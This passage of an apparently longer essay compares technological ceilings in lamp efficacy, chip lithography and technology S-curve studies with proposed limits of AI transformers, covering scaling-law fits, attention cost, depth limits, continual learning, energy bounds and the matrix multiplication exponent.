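| 1906 | Osmium | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| 1907 | Tungsten in a vacuum | 10 | 8.5 |
| 1913 | Tungsten in gas | 12 | 10.7 |
| 1935 | Coiled coil | 15 | 15.2 |

The fitted ceiling of 16.3 lm/W is a very good forecast for filament lamps. At the end of the twentieth century, a 60 W household bulb gave 14.5 lm/W and halogen lamps gave 15 to 20. But the ceiling would have failed as a forecast for lighting in general within three years, when fluorescent tubes went on sale at about 40 lm/W. The best LED products now give 14 times the fitted ceiling, and the limit for white light of good colour is 25 times that ceiling.

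A better fitting procedure would not have helped, because all five numbers are for hot wires. They would have been the same even if mercury vapour gave off no ultraviolet and crystals never glowed. Adding fluorescent tubes to the data would have raised the estimated ceiling, but those data were available only once the tubes existed.

Even the filament ceiling is less certain than the close match suggests. Fixing the ceiling at 20 lm/W raises the typical error only from 1.5 to 1.6 lm/W, and fixing it at 52 lm/W, the limit for melting tungsten, raises the error to 2.0 lm/W. Adding a sixth point, with the same 15 lm/W in 1960, moves the best ceiling to 15.4 lm/W and makes 20 lm/W a poor fit, with about twice the squared error. Most of the information about a ceiling comes from the years when efficacy is flat, so a curve identifies a plateau reliably only after the plateau has lasted for some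 time.

### Does the mechanism imply a ceiling?

An engineer in 1960 could have calculated a filament's maximum efficacy from Planck's law, the eye's response curve and the melting point of tungsten. It is 52 lm/W, or about 15 for a bulb that has to last 1,000 hours. For a fluorescent tube, the efficiency of the gas and the energy of mercury's ultraviolet photons limit efficacy to about 130 lm/W, and tubes in 1960 gave roughly 70. The engineer would have correctly predicted that household bulbs had little room to improve and that tubes could become nearly twice as efficient.

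Elsewhere, ceilings derived in this way have been badly wrong. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, tells the story of optical lithography, in which a machine uses light to project the pattern of a computer chip onto a silicon wafer. The smallest feature it can print is

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture is a measure of the lens's size, and k₁ depends on the lens's optical quality and on the light-sensitive coating of the wafer. In the late 1970s experts took k₁ to be about 1 and the shortest practical wavelength to be about 0.24 micrometres. They also thought that the aperture could not go much above 0.167. A larger lens has a shallower depth of focus, equal to 0.5 × wavelength / aperture², and chip makers wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature. An aperture of one-sixth just meets that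 requirement. The limit therefore came out at 0.24 ÷ 0.167, or 1.44 micrometres, and the industry expected X-rays or electron beams to replace light before the end of the 1980s.

Chip makers passed the limit while still using light. Lenses grew far beyond the supposed maximum, factories learned to work with less depth of focus, and k₁ fell to 0.8 in production and below 0.5 in research. By 1994 experts had lowered their estimate of the limit to about 0.2 micrometres, and they expected that optical machines would no longer be used for the most advanced work within three or four years. That forecast was also wrong, as chip makers later used ultraviolet light to print features smaller than 0.1 micrometres.

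The equation was correct, but the experts mistakenly treated the lenses, coatings and factory skills of the 1970s as if physics fixed them. Henderson argues that people in a mature industry stop noticing such assumptions because years of small improvements to one design have never required them to change any.

The filament calculation makes a similar assumption, that the bulb lasts 1,000 hours, but relaxing it makes little difference. Cutting a bulb's life by 90% raises its efficacy by only about 39%. In lithography, by contrast, raising the aperture from 0.167 to 0.43, the later value in Henderson's charts, shrinks the smallest feature 2.6-fold. A calculated limit should be trusted only after someone has checked how much it changes when each of its less firm assumptions is varied.

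The derivation also covers only the method as the engineer describes it. For example, an engineer who calculated the limit for a bare filament would have left out the infrared mirror.

### Does the job have a ceiling of its own?

In 1960 an engineer could also have calculated the maximum lumens per watt of white light without reference to any lamp. The answer would probably have been about 250 lm/W, for a smooth spectrum covering the whole visible range. The modern figure of 414 lm/W would have been hard to justify, because the calculations showing how well a few narrow bands could render colours came around 1971.

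The engineer would thus have put the function limit about 40% too low, but would still have concluded correctly that neither lamp was near it. Even 250 lm/W was 17 times the efficacy of the household bulb and more than three times that of the tube.

Pattison and colleagues see no fundamental physical reason why lamps cannot one day approach 414 lm/W. This gives little assurance that they will, because the calculation describes a spectrum without establishing whether any affordable device can produce it. An engineer in 1960 could not have used it to work out what to build.

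### How far apart are the two ceilings?

Dividing the function limit by the method limit gives the most that a change of method could ever add.

| | Household bulb | Fluorescent tube |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy around 1960 (lm/W) | 15 | about 70 |
| Method limit (lm/W) | 52 | about 130 |
| Function limit (lm/W) | 414 | 414 |
| Function limit ÷ method limit | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Function limit ÷ efficacy in 1960 | 28 | 5.9 |

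If the ratio had been close to 1, engineers could have stopped looking for a successor, because even a perfect one would have made little difference. The ratios were 8.0 and 3.2, so the search was worthwhile. The last row also shows that no white lamp of good colour could ever have more than about six times the efficacy of the 1960 tube. The best LED products now have a little over three times its efficacy.

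A large ratio does not guarantee that engineers will achieve the gain. A perfect infrared mirror would raise the filament's limit about fivefold, but engineers have realised little of that gain in a century.

### Does another mechanism already work?

In 1960, the household bulb was at a plateau of 15 lm/W. This was clearly a limit of the filament rather than of lighting itself, because fluorescent tubes had been on sale for more than twenty years and gave over four times as much light per watt.

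It was less clear whether the fluorescent tube's limit came from the method or from the job itself. Low-pressure sodium lamps were more efficient, but their light was yellow. At least three other ideas could in principle have led to a better white lamp: the infrared mirror, the two-photon phosphor, and electroluminescence, which Round and Losev had seen as a very faint glow in silicon carbide.

Electroluminescence, the right answer, would have looked like the least promising idea on this list. According to Weisbuch, people long thought it would be useful only for indicator lights or for flat displays to replace the cathode-ray tube. The two rival ideas needed much smaller improvements, but neither produced a lamp that could compete with LEDs.

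Someone asking these questions in 1960 could not have used them to predict when better lamps would arrive. White LEDs went on sale in 1996 and took more than another decade to overtake good fluorescent tubes in efficacy.

The date also depends on things outside the two competing technologies. *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016), a study of ten transitions in lithography equipment, argues that the speed of a change depends on how many problems remain in the systems around the new technology, and on how much the old technology can gain from improvements in the systems around it. Lighting fits this fairly well. Electric lamps needed power stations and wiring before most homes could use them, and in the meantime the gas mantle improved gas lighting. Henderson cites a claim that improvements in gas lighting nearly bankrupted Edison's young company.

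### Do technologies follow S-curves?

Richard Foster's 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* popularized among managers the idea that each technology follows an S-curve. In Foster's theory, a technology improves quickly, then levels off as it nears a physical limit, while a new one starts its own curve and eventually passes it. Established firms fail if they don't switch in time. One of Foster's examples was the sailing ship, whose speed depends on how efficiently sails can turn wind into motion, however much shipbuilders refine it.

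Plotting progress against total research effort gives better evidence of a technical limit than plotting it against years. A curve drawn against years can flatten because firms have stopped spending money, as lamp makers were starting to do with fluorescent tubes by 2012, whereas one drawn against effort flattens only if each further year of an engineer's work achieves less. Henderson plots lithography against both years and total research effort.

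Clayton Christensen, of Harvard Business School, examined the theory using the history of disk drives. *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992) found that new firms had an advantage over established ones when an innovation changed how the parts of a drive fitted together, but not when it improved a single component. According to Henderson, Christensen also found that components often improved far more than anyone had expected, and that a firm that forecast a limit could make the forecast come true by moving its money to a competing technology.

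Self-fulfilling forecasts make a plateau hard to interpret. If lamp makers had given up on filaments only because they believed no further improvement was possible, the flat curve would not have been evidence of a physical limit. The evaporation of tungsten is separate evidence in this case, but many industries have nothing comparable. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* points out that Christensen's later, larger theory rested on narrow evidence, mainly from disk drives, and that academic researchers had seldom tested it.

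Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested such claims on a wider range of products, examining 23 technologies in *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution* (2004) and 36 in *Demystifying Disruption* (2010). The later study covers seven markets, including lighting, computer memory, printers and painkillers. They counted a technology as new only if it worked on a different scientific principle, so the change from carbon to tungsten was an improvement to an old technology and the LED was a new one. They tracked the best product on sale for each technology. For lighting, they followed five kinds of lamp between 1879 and 2000: incandescent lamps, high-pressure and low-pressure discharge lamps, LEDs, and lamps that excite a gas with microwaves.

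Most of the 36 technologies went for years without improving and then jumped, rather than following an S-curve. Sood and Tellis also found four cases, two of them in lighting, in which an overtaken technology regained the lead, whereas in Foster's account the new technology crosses the old one once. Low-pressure discharge lamps hardly improved for almost twenty years and fell behind high-pressure ones, then improved sharply and passed them again, so the plateau was not their limit.

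*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up study, measured how long such pauses last. It modelled each of 25 technologies as a series of steps with waits between them.

| Lamp type | Average wait between steps (years) | Average step |
|---|---|---|
| Incandescent | 19.7 | 12% |
| High-pressure discharge | 10.1 | 11% |
| Low-pressure discharge | 14.0 | 31% |
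| LED | 3.6 | 40% |

Ten years without a gain in efficacy would be a much stronger sign of a limit for LEDs than for filament lamps, for which such a pause would have been quite normal.

Sood and colleagues also tested how well different curves predict. They hid the last five years of data for each technology, fitted the models to the rest, and measured the errors on a logarithmic scale. In the models' simplest versions, the logistic curve had a median error of 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.24 from assuming no further change. Their own step model had an error of 0.20, and adding information such as the number of competing technologies reduced it to 0.13. But all eight of the more elaborate models were wrong by a factor of about three or more for LED lighting, which was about to take over the market and was among the hardest technologies in the sample to forecast.

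These results are stronger evidence against using the logistic curve for short-range forecasts than against a ceiling. Five years is a short time to test a limit, and the filament fit shows that a logistic curve can estimate a plateau roughly correctly while being far off on the efficacy of individual lamps. Recording only the best product on sale also tends to produce steps in the data, because the record cannot change between launches.

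The dates are uncertain as well. LED lighting starts in 1971 in the 2010 paper and in 1965 in the 2012 paper, while microwave lamps start in 1932 in the first and 1989 in the second. A 57-year error in a starting date would badly distort the wait between steps for that lamp, so the averages in the table are best read as rough guides.

### How often does a successor arrive?

Lighting is a tempting example because better lamps were eventually found. People who look for plateaus that were later overcome will find many and conclude that plateaus are usually overcome. *Modern innovation management theory and the evolving US lighting industry* has this weakness. It tests two theories of innovation on incandescent, fluorescent, compact fluorescent and LED lamps, and finds that the theories still broadly apply. But it starts with four lamps that it already classes as disruptive, so it cannot show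 how often promising new lamps fail.

Sood and Tellis come closer to a base rate, because they included every technology that reached the market, successful or not. Of their 36 technologies, 45% never overtook the leading one. The odds were worse for the roughly 17 that entered the market with lower performance than the leader, of which only six later passed it.

LEDs belonged to this weaker group and still counted as a failure in the data, which end in 2000. Six in 17 is therefore too low an estimate of eventual success on that account, since some of the other losers may also have needed more time. Two other features of the study bias the estimate upward. It omits ideas that never left the laboratory, and because the researchers chose only markets with at least two technologies, it also omits every job for which no second method ever reached the market. One in three would have been a generous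 estimate of the chances of electroluminescence in 1960, when no such lamp was on sale.

Some challengers in lighting have also failed, or their outcome is still undecided. Colour-mixed LEDs have a higher efficacy ceiling than phosphor LEDs, but Pattison and colleagues say that manufacturers rarely use them except where people want to change the colour of the light. In lithography, X-rays have a far shorter wavelength than visible light, so their limit on feature size is much lower. IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray machines by the time Henderson wrote, but optical machines still dominated production.

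Passenger aircraft are a clearer case of a plateau that lasted. The jet airliners of the late 1950s cruised at about 900 km/h, and today's are no faster. Ordinary airliners stay below the speed of sound because drag rises steeply as they approach it. Physics allows passenger aircraft to go faster, and Concorde flew at more than 2,000 km/h from 1976 to 2003. An engineer who asked the same four questions about airliners in 1976 would have found that the method had a known barrier, the job allowed much higher speeds, the ratio was at least two, and a working alternative was already carrying passengers. Yet only 14 Concordes entered airline service. The aircraft burned far more fuel per passenger, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land. Airlines found that most passengers preferred cheaper flights to faster ones, and Concorde's were more expensive.

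## Which AI limits belong to the transformer?

Two widely discussed limits of AI come from the transformer, the 2017 neural network design behind most large language models. Long texts require a great deal of computation, and the network can compute only so much in a single pass. Newer designs and new ways of using transformers have eased both limits. A few other limits apply to any method of doing a task, and the clearest of these, for multiplying matrices, dates from November 2026.

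| Proposed limit | What it binds |
|---|---|
| Cost that grows with the square of a text's length | Transformers with full attention, and any solver for some tasks |
| Bounded computation in one pass | Transformers and many other networks that read a text in parallel |
| No learning after deployment | Mostly the way companies train and run models |
| Error that remains with unlimited size and data | In theory, anything that predicts the same text |
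| Mistakes in a test's answer key | Any solver that the test scores |
| Proved lower bounds on computation | Any solver |
| Minimum energy per operation | Any computer of a given kind |

### Inside a transformer

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention compares every token with the tokens before it, gives each earlier token a weight, and mixes in their information according to those weights. A second step then processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the network uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that control these steps, so that the tokens that came next in the training text get higher probabilities.

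Earlier language models were mostly recurrent networks, the best known being the LSTM (long short-term memory). A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size. A transformer keeps information about every earlier token, and in training it can process all the tokens of a text at once, which suits modern chips.

### The scaling law

Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 7.4 (e²) equally likely tokens.

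In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses with the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the network grows and the third as it reads more text. E, the irreducible loss, would remain if both were unlimited.

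In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They estimated E at 1.82, compared with 1.69 in the original. The DeepMind team had averaged its fitting errors instead of summing them, which made its fitting program stop too early. The mistake also produced implausibly narrow error margins, which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify.

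The two fits can be compared on Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that the DeepMind team trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Part of Chinchilla's loss | Original fit | Besiroglu and colleagues' fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Limited size | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Limited data | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.92 | 1.97 |

By the original fit, unlimited size and data would remove 12% of the loss. By the new one they would remove 8%.

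Researchers usually attribute E to the text, because many sentences can continue in several ways, and the other two terms to the method and its training. If a text recorded fair coin tosses, no predictor could average a loss below ln 2, or 0.69. Ordinary text also has a minimum loss, called its entropy. A model's loss equals this entropy plus a penalty for errors in its probabilities. The penalty can't be negative, so the entropy is a function limit on prediction.

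The E in a fitted formula is the loss that one family of models, trained in one way, would approach, which isn't necessarily that entropy. If transformers had a permanent weakness, such as being unable to use anything before the start of their context (the stretch of text they can process at once), E would include the resulting loss. E could therefore be higher than the function limit even with the right formula.

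Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, offer weak evidence that E comes from the text. They fitted the formula separately to modern transformers, 2017-style transformers and LSTMs, and got an E close to 1.9 each time. The evidence is weak because they allowed E to vary only between 1.3 and 2.2, and their small models' losses were far above E.

### Why E depends on the formula

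Fitting a different formula to the same training runs can give a very different E. The formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) has no E, so it predicts that loss would eventually fall to zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew this was impossible, because natural language has some entropy, but they saw no sign in their data that the loss was leveling off.

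Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, added one number, k, to the Hoffmann formula:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

When k = 1, this formula is the same as the original. For any other value of k, the benefit of a larger network depends on how much text it is trained on. The team fitted both formulas to several sets of training runs.

| Training runs | E with k = 1 | E with k fitted |
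|---|---|---|
| Meta's own runs | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| Farseer, a public set of 404 runs | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Hoffmann's runs | 1.91 | 1.85 |

On Meta's own runs, the new formula also predicted the loss of the largest models with an average error of 0.7% instead of 5.2%. But Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the Farseer text is almost perfectly predictable. Their fitted k was below 1, which makes the reducible part of the loss fall more slowly at large scale. A curve that levels off towards a high floor then looks much the same as one that falls slowly towards a low floor. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to stop falling, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is irreducible. The filament record was similarly ambiguous before the lamps reached their plateau.

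Even with a fixed formula, the same data can support very different predictions. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs and searched for other values of E, A, B, a and b that matched the data at least as well as the standard fitting procedure. For the same target loss, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits predicted amounts of compute that differed 14-fold to 146-fold. Some of that spread comes from poor fitting, since the standard procedure missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible still disagreed 75-fold. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, also found that differences in the formula, the training and the fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions.

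The formula is more reliable for deciding how to divide compute between model size and training data. E is a constant, so it doesn't affect the best balance between them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the recommended balance against various changes to the original analysis and found that it held up.

### Predicting text and having an ability

Even if E were known exactly, it would limit only how well a model can predict text. Much of the loss comes from choices that don't matter, such as whether an author wrote "big" or "large". The decisive step of a mathematical proof may be a few tokens out of thousands, so a model could learn to find such steps while its average loss hardly changed. A perfect predictor of human writing would also have to predict human mistakes. Developers now train models further by reinforcement learning, which rewards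 correct answers whether or not they resemble anything a person wrote, and E doesn't limit what this further training can achieve.

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) is an example of turning a loss formula into a supposed limit on ability. It uses the exponent 0.34 from Hoffmann's formula to draw a curve of scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the curve levels off near 95%. But Shukla applies 0.34 to compute, when it is the exponent for the number of parameters. If a developer balances model size and data optimally, the exponent for compute is a × b / (a + b), or about 0.15, where a and b are the exponents for parameters and data. The curve levels off because Shukla chose an S-shaped curve and anchored it to two models, so the 95% can't be derived from the scaling law.

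### Did the transformer change the slope?

The switch from recurrent networks to transformers is the best available precedent for a change of method. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on the same text with the same context of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the transformers did, but did worse on later tokens. This is what we would expect if the problem were the LSTM's fixed-size summary of earlier text, which has to hold more as the text goes on.

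Gundlach and colleagues measured how the gap changes with scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of up to 20 and 29 million parameters on web text, tuned the learning rate for each design, and fitted the best loss for each amount of compute C with

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α gives the slope on a logarithmic chart. The last column of this table follows from it.

| Design | α | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
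|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000 times as much |
| 2017-style transformer | 0.089 | 2,400 times |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 1,700 times |

Switching from LSTMs to transformers changed the slope of the line relating loss to compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Based on the fitted exponents, this ratio grows about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77.

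Improvements within the transformer mainly changed the level of its loss curve. The 2017-style version in the table uses older choices for four components, including how it marks each token's position, but its slope is nearly the same as the modern version's. Similarly, coiled wire and gas filling brought modest gains to the filament lamp, while the large gains came from a different way of making light. The comparison is loose, because an LSTM's loss wasn't approaching a floor of its own. The LSTM was limited as a method because each further improvement took many times more compute than it did with a transformer.

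The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so a single number can't describe it. This may explain why estimates vary so much. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which drew on 103 published transformers and 127 other models, put the advantage at about sevenfold in compute. Gundlach and colleagues quote a figure of 60-fold from the same research.

The extrapolations are fragile, however. Gundlach and colleagues extend their lines to 2023 levels of compute, more than 10,000 times beyond their largest runs, and estimate that all the improvements since the LSTM, including the transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. Making the difference between the two slopes 25% smaller or larger would change that factor to 485 or 35,860. They also concede that researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings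 might narrow the gap. On the other hand, the experiments used texts of only 128 tokens, which probably favoured the LSTM, given what Kaplan and colleagues found about later tokens.

The slope depends on the training text as well as the design. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) kept the transformer but trained it on text generated by smaller and smaller language models, down to one that chooses each token based only on the previous token. The exponents shifted steadily as the text got simpler. A comparison between designs is therefore fair only if they learn from the same text.

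Recurrence itself may not have been the obstacle either. In 2025 Maximilian Beck and colleagues, who develop a redesigned LSTM called xLSTM, reported that it scaled better than transformers in typical conditions and that its lead grew with longer texts. They have a stake in the result, but it suggests that the old LSTM's poor scaling is not shared by every network that keeps a running summary.

### The cost of long texts

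Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Kaplan and colleagues give the operations needed for one token as about

2N + 2 × layers × context length × width

where the width is the length of each token's list of numbers. For a standard transformer N is about 12 × layers × width², so the second term divided by the first is

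context length / (12 × width)

For a network with a width of 8,192, attention adds 1% to the computation at 1,024 tokens. It doubles the computation at about 98,000 tokens and multiplies it by eleven at a million. The quadratic part of the computation was therefore negligible in 2020 and became important only when people wanted models to process whole books and large collections of code. The memory that a transformer needs for earlier tokens also grows with the length of the text.

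Linear attention removes the quadratic term by keeping a summary of fixed size, much as recurrent networks do, but that summary can hold only a fixed amount of information. To repeat a long random string exactly, a model must store every character, so training cannot help once the string is too long for the summary to hold. Samy Jelassi and colleagues proved this in 2024 for a broad class of such models and showed that small transformers can copy very long strings.

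Many developers have settled on hybrids. Kimi Linear, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has three layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention. Moonshot reported that the model needed up to 75% less memory for earlier tokens and generated text up to six times as fast at a million tokens. But one layer in four still compares every token with every earlier one, so the quadratic term is about a quarter of its former size and grows as quickly as before.

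MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used a hybrid with mostly linear attention in its model of January 2025 but went back to full attention in October, after finding that hybrids did worse on complicated reasoning at larger scale. DeepSeek tried a third approach that year, in which an index picks out about 2,000 earlier tokens and full attention is applied only to those. The index still has to scan every earlier token, but each comparison takes much less computation.

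For some tasks, no design can avoid the quadratic cost. In 2024 Josh Alman and Hantao Yu proved that no algorithm can find the most similar pair in a large collection of documents in much less than quadratic time, provided that a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems is true. A transformer can do this task, but a network whose cost grows much more slowly than quadratically cannot. Full attention is wasteful for reading a novel, where most pairs of words are unrelated, but some tasks require all the comparisons.

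### How much can one pass compute?

A transformer with 80 layers performs 80 rounds of attention before it produces a token, whether the question is easy or hard. Each round does a lot of work in parallel, but the longest chain of steps that depend on one another has a fixed length.

Suppose a transformer reads a long list of swaps among five cups and must give their final order. The obvious method is to apply the swaps one after another, but a long enough list has more swaps than the network has layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when each gate can count its inputs and the number of gates grows at most as a power of the input's length. Most theorists believe the five-cup problem is outside this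 class. If they are right, no fixed transformer can solve it in one pass for lists of every length, although a large one may solve every list it gets in practice.

Written reasoning relaxes the limit. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap, each step depends only on the last order and the next swap, which is easy to compute in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that with a number of written steps proportional to the length of the input, a transformer can solve the cup problem and every other task that needs only a fixed amount of memory. They also proved that if the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of the length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows the same way, so the limits that remain apply to ordinary computers too.

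The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. Written steps also take time, and each one lengthens the text that attention has to cover. In a 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal found a more efficient remedy for some tasks. A transformer can solve the cup problem in a single pass if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the text's length, which means adding a fixed number of layers each time the text doubles in length.

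An LSTM doesn't have this difficulty, because it updates its summary at every token and can keep track of the cups. The transformer drops this step-by-step calculation so that it can be trained in parallel, as do many linear-attention networks. In 2024, Merrill, Sabharwal and Jackson Petty showed that several leading alternatives to the transformer fall in the same class, TC⁰. Replacing attention doesn't by itself remove this limit, but some newer designs do remove it. RWKV-7, a recurrent network from 2025, has a more flexible way of updating its summary. Its developers proved that it can handle problems like the cups in one pass, and it still trains in parallel.

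### Diffusion models and the supply of text

Ordinary language models write one token after another. A diffusion language model starts with a blank or scrambled passage and fills in many tokens at once, improving the whole over several rounds. In 2025 Shen Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters that performed about as well as a conventional model of the same size.

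LLaDA is a transformer too. Diffusion changes the order in which the model writes, which removes a speed limit that came from the writing procedure but leaves the network's other limits in place. Filling in many tokens at once also means fewer steps can build on one another, which makes problems like the cups harder unless the model takes more rounds.

Diffusion may matter more for the data term of the scaling law, B/D^b. The supply of human text is finite, but how much a model learns from each text depends on the method. In 2025, Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues compared diffusion models with conventional ones by training both repeatedly on the same fixed amount of text. The conventional models soon stopped gaining from repetition, while the diffusion models kept improving for many more passes and ended with a lower loss, though they needed much more compute. Part of the apparent data shortage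 is therefore due to the conventional training method.

### Learning after deployment

A language model in use normally keeps the same parameters however many conversations it has. It can use what someone tells it while the text stays in its context, and it can save notes for later, but neither changes its parameters.

A company could update a transformer every night by the same procedure that trained it, so attention isn't what stops models from learning after release. But the company would have to repeat its safety tests after every update, and the new training would tend to damage old skills. Psychologists described this damage, called catastrophic forgetting, in small neural networks in 1989. It affects networks that learn by small adjustments to shared parameters, including recurrent ones. It can't be a limit of the job itself, because people keep learning all their lives without losing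 most of what they knew.

Researchers at MIT tested a partial remedy in 2025 with a system called SEAL. The model reads a passage, writes notes on it, and trains on those notes. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33% before any training. But as the model trained on more passages, its accuracy on earlier ones fell. Google's Titans design, from about the same time, adds a small memory network to the transformer. This network keeps updating its own parameters during use, while the main network stays unchanged.

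### Noise and energy

Some limits come from how people score a task. In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues checked a sample of questions from the MMLU benchmark and estimated that 6.5% contained an error, such as a wrong answer in the key. A perfect solver would lose marks on some of these questions, so a plateau a few points below 100% may show only that models have reached the limit of the test.

Physics limits the energy efficiency of computing. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation. If an operation erases a thousand bits, the chip uses about 250,000 times the minimum.

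Conventional silicon chips will probably stop well short of the efficiency limit that Landauer's principle sets for any computer that erases information, because they also lose energy in wires and through leakage. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that these chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the processors of the time. That factor of 200 is a limit of the method. Landauer's limit isn't final either, since a computer that never erased anything could in theory use less energy.

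Neither figure limits what an AI system can do with a given number of operations. In 2025, Forethought, a research organisation, estimated that better software and chips together could bring many orders of magnitude of improvement before reaching physical limits.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a transformer's computation, shows how researchers can prove that a limit belongs to the job. A matrix is a table of numbers, here with n rows and n columns. Multiplying two of them the way schools teach takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81, and researchers have been lowering the exponent since. It can't be less than 2, because the answer contains n² numbers, and many researchers expected 2 to be the true value.

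By the 2010s progress had almost stopped. The best algorithms all came from analysing one algebraic identity from the 1980s in increasing detail. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that this exact approach could never bring the exponent below 2.3725, and that a wide family of variations could never bring it below 2.3078. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described the record then, just under 2.373, as the furthest the method could go.

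These barriers were limits of the methods, and mathematicians could prove them without knowing whether a better method existed. By 2024 a modified version of the old technique had reached 2.371, slightly below the narrow barrier of 2.3725 but well above the barrier for the wider family.

A new method overcame the wider barrier in the autumn of 2026. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), OpenAI reported an exponent below 2.258 in its collection of machine-generated mathematics in late September, and one of 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. The method starts from the behaviour of polynomial multiplication. Other researchers soon proved the result in their own ways and extended it to other number systems. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the result and gives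 an explicit algorithm.

| Date | Result | Exponent | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen's algorithm | 2.81 | – |
| 2015 | Barrier | 2.3725 | The exact approach of the time |
| 2015 | Barrier | 2.3078 | A wide family of variations |
| 2024 | Best algorithm | 2.371 | – |
| October 2026 | New algorithm | 2.25 | – |
| Autumn 2026 | Barrier | 2.25 | Arguments of the new kind |
| November 2026 | Lower bound | 2.25 | All algorithms |

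Three of the mathematicians who confirmed the October result, Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam, also proved that arguments of its kind could not go below 9/4. The situation then looked much as it had in 2015, with a method at its limit and the true exponent somewhere between 2 and the latest record. Another new method might have beaten 9/4, as this one had beaten 2.3078.

On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4. If one did, it could repeatedly compress a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. This would eventually reduce the resources the networks need below a minimum established by a separate proof, which is a contradiction. The program Lean has checked the result for algorithms that add, subtract and multiply, and Strassen showed in 1973 that, in most number systems, allowing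 division doesn't change the exponent.

The lower bound also shows how wrong a guess about the function limit can be. For matrices with a million rows, ignoring constant factors, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2 would have cut the work about 170-fold, while lowering it to 2.25 cuts the work only about fivefold. Researchers who believed the exponent could reach 2 were right that their methods were far from the best possible, but they overestimated the possible speedup by a factor of more than 30.

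The bound applies to people, transformers and any future design, but only for the task the theorem defines, which is multiplying any two matrices exactly, with the work measured by how the number of arithmetic operations grows with n. Maier expects no effect on practical computing. Finding an approximate answer and multiplying matrices that are mostly zeros are different tasks with different limits.

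## How far does the comparison with AI hold?

The history of lamps shows that a method can stop improving before the job reaches its limit. Filament bulbs stopped improving at 15 lm/W, although more efficient lamps were still possible. The transformer is likewise one method of doing the jobs people give to AI, so if transformers stopped improving, that alone would not show that AI had reached its limit.

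The argument is sound, but it gives no reason to think that transformers are near a plateau, that a better method exists, or that one would arrive soon. Fluorescent tubes went on sale three years after the coiled-coil bulb of 1935, but white LEDs took nearly sixty years more. The jet airliner of the 1950s still has no faster successor in service.

### Is AI levelling off?

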